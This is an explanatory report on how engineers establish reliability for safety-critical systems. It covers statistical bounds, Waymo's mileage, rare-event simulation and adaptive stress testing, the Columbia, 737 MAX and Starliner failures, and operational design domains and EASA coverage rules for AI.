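If tests cannot supply enough confidence, some has to come from other evidence, such as the developer's record. Suppose a company has used the same method on ten projects and all ten met their reliability target. If we know nothing else about the method's success rate, then after n successes the chance that the next project will meet its target is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For ten projects that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance of missing the target. Even this estimate assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between programs.

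A mathematical proof can cover every input at once, which no set of tests can do. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argued that engineers should design systems with proof in mind, using few interacting components and simple interactions. But a proof applies only to a formal description of the program and its surroundings. A valid proof that relied on Ariane 4's limits on horizontal velocity would not have saved Ariane 5, which exceeded those limits.

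Conservative Bayesian methods combine such evidence with test results and need very little input from the assessor. In 2011 Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Littlewood and two colleagues proposed that an assessor state a single belief that the evidence supports, then assume the least favourable distribution consistent with it. Suppose proofs and design analysis make an assessor 90% confident that a program has no dangerous fault. If it has one, its failure rate could be anything. The program then runs for t₀ hours without failing.

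Let x be the chance that a faulty program would have survived this long. It would survive a second period of the same length with probability x again, so the chance of a clean second period, given the first, is

(0.9 + 0.1x²)/(0.9 + 0.1x).

The worst possible value of x is about 0.49, which makes the chance 97%. The ignorant observer could claim only 50%. For longer periods the figure falls, but never below 90%, even over the whole life of a fleet. This answers the objection that Bayesian results depend on an elaborate and arbitrary prior. The assessor must still justify the starting 90%, and one who started at 50% could claim only 83% for the second period. The argument therefore depends on evidence that the program is free of faults, which is hard to check, though proof and analysis can help.

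Another response is to require less reliability of any one program. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines that did not let anyone assume safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. About 30,000 realistic tests without a failure would support that figure, and a separate protection system can provide the rest of the safety. Aviation's software standard set no numerical target for software errors and relied instead on good development practice. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most critical class of software, while acknowledging that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

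### From 275 million miles to robotaxis

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to automated cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a car would have to drive about 275 million miles (3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸)) without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

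The required distance is much greater if the cars sometimes kill people, or if the claim is more precise. Estimating a fatality rate near the human one to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles of driving. If automated cars were 20% safer than people, testers would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating it. Injuries are much more common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish safety by test-driving before release, at least for deaths and injuries, and that some uncertainty would remain even with other methods.

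Robotaxi companies have since driven distances that seemed out of reach in 2016. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Quartz (2026) gives a total of over 220 million up to March, so the fleet was covering about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, it would cover Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles in about 16 months.

Waymo calculates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had 55 more crashes with a serious injury or death, which makes Waymo's rate 95% lower. These figures imply about 58 crashes for human drivers and three for Waymo, a difference too large to attribute to chance. An independent study of about 50 million miles, reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

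Deaths alone are still too few to support a strong claim. At the national rate, human drivers would be involved in about three deaths over 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed to meet the 95% standard. Whether the record includes any deaths depends on what counts as a failure. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco crashed into a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. In August 2026, as CBS News reported, a man in Dallas died after a car struck him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane. Counting one such death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, so analysts should choose their definition before they see the results. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, which avoids disputes about blame but includes some crashes that no driver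 could have prevented.

The comparison also covers limited conditions. Waymo's benchmark leaves out freeways, its cities have almost no snow, and the benchmark could not be adjusted for the time of day. Software changes are another difficulty because a fix can introduce a new fault. Strictly, the 3/n bound for the latest version can use only the miles that version has driven, unless engineers have good reason to believe the changes did no harm.

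The mileage does support the claim that these vehicles have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers on the streets where they operate, a claim that would have been impossible in 2016. But the vehicles were already carrying passengers when they drove those miles, so the evidence does not overturn Kalra and Paddock's conclusion about testing before release.

### Why a clean record says least about rare conditions

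Most tests sampled at random from real use take place in nominal conditions. If an automated car completes a million trips without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its overall failure rate is below 3 per million trips. But if one trip in 10,000 involves an emergency stop on ice, only about 100 trips tested that condition, and the same bound for those trips is 3 per 100. A car that fails in 3% of emergency stops on ice would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 100 without a failure.

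This hardly matters in the original city, where the overall bound already allows for how rarely ice occurs, but it matters a great deal when conditions change. If the company moves to a city where one trip in ten involves an emergency stop on ice, failures could occur on 0.3% of all trips, 1,000 times the bound that the million clean trips seemed to establish. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that engineers had no method for testing a program in one environment and predicting its reliability in another.

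### Importance sampling

Engineers can learn more about rare conditions by testing them more often than they occur, then correcting for having done so. This is importance sampling. Let f(x) be the probability of condition x in real use, and q(x) the probability with which the tester chooses it. After N tests with conditions x₁ to x_N, the estimate of the failure probability is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ I(xᵢ) f(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

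where I(xᵢ) is 1 if the system failed test i and 0 if it passed. The ratio f/q is a weight that reduces the influence of conditions the tester has over-represented. On average the estimate equals the true probability, provided that q is above zero wherever a failure can occur.

Suppose that one trip in 1,000 involves an emergency stop on ice, that the car fails in 2% of those stops, and that it never fails otherwise. The true failure probability is 0.001 × 0.02, or 2 in 100,000. A thousand random trips would show no failure 98% of the time. If the tester instead makes half of the 1,000 tests emergency stops on ice, the car will fail about ten of them. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 10 × 0.002/1,000, which is again 2 in 100,000. Its standard error is about 31%. Random sampling would need about half a million trips to get the same standard error.

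The tester has to know roughly where the failures are. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* describes a way to find out. A statistical model estimates the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions, and the estimate is updated after each simulated test and used to choose new tests near the boundary. DNV, which certifies ships and other industrial equipment, then draws some tests from the suspected failure region and the rest from normal operation. It calls this a defensive mixture, because the ordinary tests limit the effect on the results if the model is wrong. In simulations of a car following another vehicle and of a small drone holding its height, the method gave steadier estimates and tighter upper bounds than random sampling.

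A defensive mixture can still miss a failure region that nobody suspected. Suppose low sun also blinds the car's cameras and causes a failure on one trip in 10,000. The 500 ordinary tests in the example have about a 95% chance of missing it. The tester would then probably report 2 failures in 100,000 trips when the true figure is 12, with a small standard error that does not reflect the missed failures.

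### Subset simulation

Subset simulation, which Siu-Kui Au and James Beck introduced in 2001 for structural engineering, does not require a good guess about where the failures are. It approaches them through a series of less extreme events. If F₁ contains F₂, which contains F₃, and so on down to the failure itself, F_m, then

P(F_m) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(F_m | F_{m−1}).

To estimate how often two aircraft nearly collide, for example, an engineer simulates 1,000 random encounters and keeps the closest 100. If these all came within 3 kilometres, F₁ is the event that two aircraft come within 3 kilometres of each other, and its estimated probability is 0.1. The engineer then makes small random changes to the 100 encounters to produce 900 more, rejecting any change that keeps the aircraft more than 3 kilometres apart. The rule for accepting changes keeps each kind of encounter as common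 as it would be among random encounters within 3 kilometres. The closest 100 of the resulting 1,000 define F₂, and the engineer repeats the process.

If a near collision has a probability of one in a million, six such steps reach it, since 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶. These steps take 1,000 + 5 × 900 = 5,500 simulations. If all the simulations were independent, the standard error would be about 23%, and random sampling would need over 18 million runs to match it. In practice the error is larger because each new encounter resembles the one it came from.

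The method depends on a measure of how close each run came to failing, such as the distance between the aircraft. A program that fails only when pressure is below 10, and works at 11, gives the search no near misses to follow. The search can also settle on one kind of near miss and never reach another kind that leads to failure more often.

### Adaptive stress testing

Ritchie Lee, Mykel Kochenderfer and colleagues developed adaptive stress testing to find the most likely way for a system to fail. In 2015 they applied it to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They looked for near mid-air collisions, which they defined as two aircraft passing within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

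A search program controls everything uncertain in a simulated encounter, including how both aircraft manoeuvre. It receives a reward if the aircraft nearly collide and otherwise a penalty that grows with the miss distance. At each step it also receives the log probability of the disturbance it chose. These add up to the log probability of the whole sequence, so the program learns to find more probable failures. A sequence that needs one disturbance with a probability of 1 in 1,000 scores −6.9, while one that needs four disturbances of 1 in 10 each scores −9.2.

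The program found near mid-air collisions in roughly a fifth of the encounters the researchers gave it. With the same computing effort, it found more of them than random simulation did, and more probable ones. In some, the two aircraft crossed in altitude after the collision avoidance system issued its advice but before the pilot responded, so following the advice brought them closer together. These cases show designers a specific weakness, the interaction between the timing of advice and the pilot's delay. The researchers later extended the method to look for encounters in which one collision avoidance system fails and another does not.

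The search program chose the disturbances, so the figure of one fifth does not estimate how often ACAS X fails. The overall risk can also be much higher than the probability of the most likely failure. If that failure has a probability of one in a million, and 10,000 others each have a probability of one in a billion, the total is 11 in a million. A search that finds no failures puts no upper limit on the risk unless engineers can show that it would have found a failure if one existed.

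### When the model of the environment is wrong

Importance sampling and subset simulation can estimate how often failures occur, while adaptive stress testing looks for examples of them, so an error in the model affects them differently. Suppose that emergency stops on ice are ten times as common as the model assumes. If ice causes all the failures, the two frequency estimates will be ten times too low, and more simulations will only narrow the error bars around the wrong number. Adaptive stress testing may rank the failure on ice below less likely ones, but the failure it finds is still real.

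If the simulated tyres grip ice too well, the car may never fail in simulation. Adaptive stress testing will then find no failures, and importance sampling will estimate the failure probability as zero, with a low upper bound. DNV therefore makes its bound conditional on a sufficiently realistic simulator and an appropriate description of normal operation.

If the simulated tyres grip less than real ones, all of these methods will produce failures that could not happen on a road. Search methods are especially prone to this because they look for any conditions in which the simulated car fails, including those where the simulator is wrong. Engineers can check such a failure by repeating the stop on a test track, but they have no comparable check for an estimate of one failure in a billion hours, because that would again require 3 billion hours of testing.

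## Columbia, the 737 MAX and Starliner: later failures outside the tested conditions

Engineers on the Space Shuttle, the Boeing 737 MAX airliner and the Starliner space capsule all had test results to support their belief that the vehicle was safe. But the Shuttle tests used smaller debris than the piece that hit Columbia, the 737 MAX tests used fewer cockpit alarms than the pilots faced, and the Starliner tests ran the thrusters cooler than they ran in flight.

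### Columbia: a formula for small debris

The Space Shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003 while returning to Earth, killing its seven crew members. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traced the loss to a piece of insulating foam that came off the external fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and broke open the leading edge of the left wing. During re-entry, hot gas entered the wing through the hole.

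Engineers had film of the strike by the second day of the flight, but no view of the damage. They estimated it with Crater, a formula that earlier engineers had fitted to tests in which small projectiles hit the Shuttle's heat-resistant tiles. For given materials, Crater makes the depth of the damage proportional to

d (L/d)^0.45 (V − V*)^(2/3),

where L and d are the length and diameter of the projectile, V is its speed perpendicular to the tile, and V* is the speed needed to break the tile's coating.

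The largest projectiles in those tests had a volume of 3 cubic inches. In a briefing during the flight, Boeing's engineers estimated the foam's volume at 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times as large. The Board's report uses 1,200 cubic inches, which is 400 times as large. If shape and speed stay the same, the formula makes depth proportional to diameter, so a piece with 640 times the volume should dig 8.6 times as deep (the cube root of 640). Nobody had checked whether that relationship held for anything so big.

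The Crater formula predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the tiles. The engineers discounted this because the formula had overestimated the damage in tests with small pieces and ignored a denser layer at the base of each tile. The title of the briefing slide referred to the "conservatism" of the test data, and a line lower down described the flight condition as "significantly outside of test database". A formula that overestimates the damage from 3-cubic-inch pieces of foam may overestimate or underestimate the damage from a 1,920-cubic-inch piece.

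The leading edge was made of panels of reinforced carbon-carbon, a hard and brittle composite, rather than tiles. The engineers had a different model for these panels, based on ice impacts. It predicted that ice would go through a panel at impact angles above 15 degrees, and their analysis of the foam's path allowed for angles of up to 21 degrees. Because foam is less dense than ice, they judged that the foam would not go through a panel at 21 degrees. Some of them were uneasy about this extrapolation. Engineers asked for images of the wing in orbit, but mission managers did not pursue the request.

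After the accident, investigators fired foam at real panels with a gas gun at the Southwest Research Institute in Texas. In July 2003 they shot a 1.67-pound block at about 775 feet per second into a panel from another Shuttle. It made a hole roughly 16 inches across, which many people had found hard to believe something so light could do. Light foam slows down almost at once in air, so the Shuttle had run into it at over 500 miles an hour.

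At that speed the block carried about 15,600 foot-pounds of energy. The original specification required the panels to withstand 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a small coin dropped from six inches. According to the Board's findings, which Spaceflight Now reproduced, the panels were much tougher than specified, and Crater was inadequate for assessing such damage.

Foam had come off the same part of the tank on at least six earlier missions without causing a disaster, but this was weak evidence that losing foam was safe. If each such loss had a 39% chance of destroying the Shuttle, all six flights would still have survived about 5% of the time (0.61⁶). The past flights seemed reassuring nonetheless, and the Board saw the same normalization of deviance as before the Challenger accident.

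### The 737 MAX: a fault without its alarms

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and the engine housings tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was high. Boeing added a software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose back down by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

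MCAS originally worked only at high speed and could move the stabilizer by about 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later extended it to low speed, where the tail has less effect, and raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees. The earlier version also needed a high load factor before it would act. An aircraft approaching a stall slowly does not reach a high load factor, so Boeing removed that condition, and the new version could act on a reading from a single angle-of-attack sensor.

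On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, and on 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed near Addis Ababa. The accidents killed 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor reported an angle of attack that was too high, by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

Boeing had considered the possibility that MCAS would activate by mistake. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes how engineers made a simulator move the stabilizer at the rate and for the time that MCAS would, and watched how pilots responded. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavier and noticed the nose drop.

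A faulty sensor has many other effects. On the accident flights, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and alerts reported that the two sides of the cockpit disagreed about airspeed and altitude. Boeing simulated none of these warnings, because it wanted to study the response to an MCAS failure whatever the cause. This form of fault injection therefore reproduced only one effect of the sensor fault.

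Boeing assumed from these tests and FAA guidance that pilots would readily recognise the problem, trim the aircraft back immediately and, if the movement continued, follow the procedure for a runaway stabilizer, which includes switching off the electric trim. It therefore rated the hazard as "major", which limited the allowed probability of the failure to one in 100,000. A "catastrophic" rating would have set the limit at one in a billion and ruled out a design in which a single failure could cause the accident.

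After revising MCAS in 2016, Boeing had pilots reassess the hazard in a motion simulator, and the rating stayed the same. Boeing's assessment assumed that pilots would respond in about four seconds. But according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, a Boeing test pilot in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond to a simulated MCAS failure and found the result catastrophic.

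The increase in authority also made partial corrections more dangerous. A pilot who trimmed back one degree after each activation would more than cancel a 0.6-degree movement, but a 2.5-degree movement would leave the stabilizer 1.5 degrees further out of trim each time. MCAS could activate again five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming, and on the Lion Air flight it did so more than 20 times in six minutes.

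The assumed response was possible. The same Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight, and that crew eventually switched off the electric trim and landed safely. But they switched it off only after several activations, and the captain turned it back on once before switching it off for good. The NTSB found that none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed. It concluded that Boeing's assessment did not adequately account for how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots.

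Most of the NTSB's seven recommendations covered more than the 737 MAX, because FAA guidance allowed any manufacturer to make the same assumptions. The NTSB asked the FAA to require assessments to include every alert a fault could trigger, and to develop better ways to check how pilots actually respond. Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once for each high reading.

### Starliner in 2019: a mission tested in pieces

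Boeing built Starliner to carry astronauts to the International Space Station for NASA. Its first flight, in December 2019, carried no crew. The capsule set its clock from the Atlas V rocket at the wrong point in the countdown, so the clock was about 11 hours off. Soon after separating from the rocket, the capsule behaved as if it were in a different part of the mission, and its thrusters used so much propellant that it could not reach the station.

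Boeing had tested the software for each phase of this mission separately. John Mulholland, then Boeing's programme manager, told reporters in February 2020 that a continuous run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours, and that the team had thought it more sensible to break the mission into chunks. The launch test ended when the capsule separated from the rocket. A later test started with its own clock setting, so neither test ran the capsule on a clock time it had read from the rocket.

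Testing two phases separately can miss this kind of fault even when both tests are run without error. Suppose the first phase should pass a time of 0.5 hours to the second but passes 11.5 instead. The first test will miss the mistake if it does not check that number, and the second will miss it if the tester types in 0.5.

Engineers then searched the rest of the software while the capsule was in orbit. They found an error that could have made the service module, which the capsule discards before re-entry, fire the wrong thrusters and bump into the capsule. They corrected the error a few hours before landing. Boeing had tested that software with an emulator in place of the real thruster controller, much as Ariane 5's engineers had replaced the inertial units with software models.

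NASA classed the flight as a high-visibility close call. Research & Development World quotes NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel as finding that "there is no single test facility that can perform end-to-end" testing of the integrated electronics and software, so the team could not simply have chosen to test the whole system in one place.

### Starliner in 2024: thrusters hotter than in their tests

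Starliner first carried astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, in June 2024. As it approached the International Space Station, its computers shut down five of the small thrusters on its service module because the pressure in their combustion chambers was too low. The capsule could no longer move forward or fully control its orientation. Controllers got four of the thrusters working again by firing them briefly one at a time, and the capsule docked. NASA later brought it home without a crew, and the astronauts returned on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

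NASA released its investigation report in February 2026 and declared the flight a Type A mishap, its most serious category. SpaceQ (2026) reproduces the report's list of probable causes. Some of the oxidizer, the liquid that burns the fuel, turned to vapour on its way to the thrusters, so less of it arrived. Teflon seals in the oxidizer valves had also bulged into the flow. The guidance system made both problems worse by commanding so many firings.

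Heat caused the vapour and worsened the bulging. The thrusters sat in housings called doghouses, where they absorbed heat from the sun, from their own repeated firing and from larger engines next to them. According to New Space Economy's summary of the report, engineers had run the qualification tests on isolated thrusters, without the heat of the neighbouring engines, and had cooled them between runs to save time.

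Cooling a thruster between test runs can remove most of the heat buildup that a long firing sequence should reveal. Suppose each burst adds 20 degrees, and half of the accumulated heat remains when the next burst begins. The thruster's peak temperature then climbs towards 40 degrees above its starting temperature. If active cooling leaves only a tenth of the heat, the peak never exceeds about 22 degrees above the starting temperature, however many bursts the engineers run.

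Even before the 2019 flight, tests had shown that thruster temperatures "could exceed qualification limits", according to the report quoted in The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026). Thrusters also failed on both uncrewed flights, including three on the service module in 2022. The capsule recorded chamber pressure too slowly to capture the shortest firings, which lasted about five milliseconds, and engineers attributed some of the failures to faulty sensors. NASA then accepted the risk for the crewed flight "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues".

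Engineers struggled to reproduce the failure even after they knew it had happened. At a test site in White Sands, New Mexico, they heated a new thruster and repeated the firings from the flight, but SpaceNews reported in July 2024 that it had not become as hot as the flight data suggested it should. Boeing's *Starliner thruster ground testing complete, data reviews underway* (2024) reports that one sequence contained more than 1,000 pulses. The test thruster lost thrust, as had happened in orbit, only after the engineers made the firings more demanding.

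When engineers took the test thruster apart, they found a swollen seal. The Space Review's *Starliner's uncertain future* reports that Steve Stich, who managed the programme at NASA, called this "a bit of a surprise". He also said that NASA could not be certain the ground tests had reproduced the conditions in orbit, because the thrusters had malfunctioned at different temperatures and after different numbers of pulses. That uncertainty was a good reason to bring the astronauts home in another spacecraft.

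Some of Starliner's failures had causes other than heat. Seven of the eight helium lines in the service module leaked because oxidizer had degraded their seals over time and some seals fitted poorly. A thruster on the crew capsule failed during the return, probably because leftover propellant had corroded it, and losing one more would have made the capsule uncontrollable. A short firing test of new hardware would not reveal either problem, since both take time to develop.

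*Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) reports that Boeing has added heat barriers and metal parts that carry heat away, and has changed the software to fire the thrusters less often. In ground tests, these changes kept the thrusters about 100°F cooler. An uncrewed flight in January 2027 should show whether they work in orbit. Boeing is also redesigning the valve part that holds the seal, and the new part has to pass its own tests before a crew flies in 2028.

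### Would anyone have chosen these tests beforehand?

After an accident, investigators know the outcome, and the missing test looks obvious. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out rate that outcome as more likely than people who don't, and are largely unaware of the knowledge's influence on them.

Many untested conditions also do no harm. The Columbia investigators found an example in the bolt catchers, which trap the pieces of exploding bolts when the Shuttle's boosters separate. NASA had certified them by extrapolating from an analysis of similar catchers and had never tested the ones that flew. When the Board had some tested, they fell short of the required safety factor of 1.4, but the Board did not blame them for the accident. Managers had also accepted more than 3,000 waivers for parts whose failure could destroy a Shuttle, and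 foam was one of many concerns.

Suppose a programme has 200 untested conditions, each with an independent one in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is about 18%. If engineers can afford to test and fix only 20 conditions and choose them at random, the chance falls to about 16.5%, which hardly seems worth the expense. If the risk is instead uneven, and they choose 20 conditions that carry half of it, the chance falls to about 10%. For Columbia, the 737 MAX and Starliner, it is therefore useful to ask whether anything known at the time should have given the missing tests higher priority.

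In most of these cases, an earlier warning should have prompted action. Before the flights that went wrong, it was on record that foam had come off the Shuttle's tank on earlier missions, that a 737 MAX test pilot had reacted too slowly, and that Starliner's own test data had raised doubts about its thruster temperatures.

It is harder to know how many equally worrying results were not followed by failures, because those cases rarely get long reports. No comparable warning preceded Starliner's 2019 timer error, though the handover from rocket to capsule was an obvious place to look for faults.

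A test is worth running if it costs less than p × d × H, where p is the chance that the condition hides a serious fault, d is the chance that the test reveals the fault in time, and H is the harm the test would then prevent, in dollars. If p is one in 1,000, d is one half and H is $10 billion, the test is worth running if it costs less than $5 million.

By that standard, the 737 MAX test is the hardest omission to defend. Boeing already had the simulator and the pilots, and needed only to feed in a false sensor reading so that the alarms also came on. A 25-hour run of Starliner's software would also have cost little compared with the second uncrewed flight that Boeing had to make. Testing the thrusters together in their housing, in a vacuum and beside the larger engines, would have cost much more, but letting them stay hot between runs would only have taken more time.

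Columbia is the most difficult case because a full-scale impact test destroys a wing panel, and the Board found that NASA had too few spares. There was also no time to set up a test during the flight. A realistic programme would have tested large pieces of foam years earlier, when flights first lost them. Even without those tests, the engineers could have treated the effect of a large foam strike as unknown, which would have strengthened the case for photographing the wing.

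Schedules can distort all of these judgements. The Space Review, citing the investigation, reports that Starliner's programme spent 41 months of the five years before its crewed flight within six months of a planned launch date. An eight-month test cannot fit before a launch that is less than six months away, even though the delays eventually left time for several such tests. Some staff also felt that they had to prove the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it was safe. Thiokol's engineers faced the same reversal of the burden of proof the night before Challenger's launch.

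### Looking for the limits of safe flight

A more systematic approach is to choose test conditions from past accidents and then search for the point at which control is lost. NASA researchers worked on this for aircraft before the 737 MAX existed. Belcastro's *Validation and Verification of Future Integrated Safety-Critical Systems Operating under Off-Nominal Conditions* cites an analysis of 126 loss-of-control accidents between 1979 and 2009 that killed 6,087 people. The accidents usually involved several conditions together, such as ice, a failed component and a mistaken crew response.

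Automatic flight systems of the time mainly handled nominal conditions and often handed control back to the pilots when something went wrong. Belcastro wanted future systems to help in such emergencies, so testers would have to show that they worked there. She thought that demonstrating a system in a few selected conditions was not enough, and that testers should try to expose its weaknesses and map the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions.

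She accepted that there are too many conditions to analyse, simulate and test them all. She therefore proposed using mathematical analysis and large numbers of simulations to search the whole envelope for problems, simulators with real pilots to examine the worst regions, and flight tests to check whether the simulations are right. Her process also includes assessing the predictions and stating a level of confidence in those for conditions that testers cannot safely reproduce. The engineers who used Crater had no stated confidence level for its prediction about a piece of foam 640 times larger than any in their data.

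NASA's Langley Research Center flew a remotely controlled model of an airliner, at 5.5% of full size, to check simulations of stalls and spins without risking a crew. Engineers matched the model's weight and balance to the real aircraft's so that it would move in the same way. Its motions were about 4.3 times as quick, because the time a motion takes shrinks with the square root of the scale. A small, slow model cannot reproduce every aerodynamic effect of speed and size, so its results still need some extrapolation.

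Testing the 737 MAX this way would have included the crew's response. Belcastro lists inappropriate crew response alongside system faults among the adverse conditions on board, so a tester would combine a false sensor reading with a slow or partial reaction. The list is drawn from past accidents, so it could have suggested faulty sensors and confused pilots, but no earlier accident had involved MCAS. Engineers would still have had to work out what a new function might do when its input was wrong.

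## Automated vehicles and aircraft: defining and covering the permitted conditions

An engineer can specify a relief valve by stating the pressure at which it must open. Nobody can write an equivalent rule for a neural network that finds pedestrians in camera images, because nobody can say which patterns of millions of pixel values show a pedestrian. Developers instead give the network many labelled examples, and a training algorithm adjusts its internal numbers until it labels most of them correctly. Engineers specify conventional systems by deriving requirements for the parts from requirements for the whole. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, notes that a trained network's behaviour can be hard to describe fully in this way.

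The fault behind a failed test is also harder to fix. Wiesbrock (2026) points out in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* that when a network misclassifies a cat as a dog, its developers cannot find the faulty line of code and correct it. They can retrain the network, but that may change its outputs for other inputs.

Developers can still specify where the system has to work and how often it must be correct there. The first specification is called the operational design domain (ODD).

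### What an ODD contains

Kaakai and colleagues trace the operational design domain (ODD) to the car industry. The standard ISO 34501 defines an ODD as the conditions for which developers design a driving automation system, including limits on weather, place and time of day. A companion standard, ISO 34503, sorts these conditions into scenery (roads, junctions, lane markings), environment (rain, fog, light) and dynamic elements (other traffic, the vehicle's own speed).

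Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, wrote an ODD in a form that a computer can check. Their template can make one condition depend on another, for example by requiring lanes wider than 2.6 metres if the ODD includes lorries. They also distinguish a restrictive ODD, which permits only the conditions it lists, from a permissive one, which permits everything it does not exclude. A permissive ODD allows flooded roads unless it excludes them, while a restrictive ODD that lists only dry and wet surfaces forbids them. However, a restrictive ODD does not protect against flooded roads if it leaves out road surfaces altogether.

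In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) defined an operational design domain (ODD) for a car that parks itself. They started from hazards, such as hitting a pedestrian hidden behind an object, and traced each to measurable conditions. For example, rain counts as heavy from 0.77 centimetres an hour, and the thickest of five grades of fog cuts visibility to less than 60 metres. They then refined the limits with a decision tree, which learned a series of yes-or-no thresholds from simulated runs.

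Engineers would need to check limits that a program has learned in this way. For example, when rain exceeds 1.84 centimetres an hour and speed exceeds about 57 km/h, two of the refined rules place the car inside its ODD if visibility is below 2.6 kilometres and outside it if visibility is better. An engineer would not choose this limit. It presumably reflects which simulated runs happened to go well.

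Developers must also decide what the system does when conditions fall outside the ODD. Under SAE J3016, the car industry's scale of automation, a Level 3 system may prompt a person to take over. A Level 4 system must reach a "minimal risk condition" without help, for example by pulling over and stopping. Both must detect the change in conditions early enough to respond. A car at 60 km/h covers 50 metres in the three seconds it might take to detect a fog bank, and it must then slow down in the fog. Testers therefore also need to cover some conditions just outside the ODD.

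### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

A car can cause harm inside its operational design domain (ODD) even when nothing in it has broken. For example, low sun can hide a cyclist from a camera that is working as designed. ISO 21448, a 2022 road-vehicle standard, covers this kind of hazard under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It sorts scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether the system handles them safely.

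| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Developers confirm by testing that the system copes | Developers improve the system or restrict its ODD |
| **Unknown** | The system copes, but nobody has evidence of it | Developers search for these scenarios and show that the remaining risk is acceptable |

Random driving, fuzz testing and adaptive stress testing can all turn an unknown unsafe scenario into a known one. Developers can then repair the system, which makes the scenario a known safe one if the repair succeeds, or exclude the scenario from the ODD. Exclusion works only if the vehicle can recognise the scenario. For example, excluding low sun helps little if the car cannot detect when the sun is blinding its camera.

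Testers can estimate how often unknown scenarios will turn up, even though they cannot list them. If testers sort n randomly sampled scenes into types, and m types occur exactly once, the chance that the next scene belongs to a new type is about m/n. The statistician I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. With 20,000 scenes and 40 types seen once, the chance is 0.2%, or one scene in 500. The estimate depends on how finely the testers divide scenes into types, and they cannot use it to predict whether the new scenes will be dangerous.

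### The European demand for complete coverage

In a March 2024 concept paper, EASA asks applicants to verify that their test data cover the whole ODD "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness". One method it suggests is to divide the ODD into hypercubes, boxes with one dimension for each parameter, and count the data points in each. Coverage is the share of boxes that contain at least one data point.

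Applicants should also evaluate the model's performance over all pairs of ODD parameters. They should check that small fluctuations, such as sensor noise, do not disrupt its output, and test it in adverse conditions such as snow and fog. The paper applies only to models that stop learning before approval.

Complete coverage is not yet a general legal requirement. EASA says the concept paper is not definitive or detailed guidance, but the agency can refer to it in individual certification projects. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* listed February 2026 as the end of the consultation, and AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026.

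In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper and invited comments until 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and operations with no person present. In its paper for a conference that September, EASA still described both texts as proposals.

The agency has also left much of the method to applicants. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation (2026)* criticises the limited guidance on how to turn assumptions about a whole system's operation into an ODD for its learned part. The 2024 concept paper does not specify how complete a test set has to be.

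### A collision-avoidance system in bins

*From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a strict standard that divides the range of each parameter into bins and requires at least one test in every relevant combination of bins. The team, at the German Aerospace Center, tried this on VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS X that uses neural networks to advise a pilot to climb or descend. Five variables describe an encounter with another aircraft, called the intruder.

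| Variable | Range | Bins |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder's altitude relative to own aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 feet | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 feet a minute | 32 |
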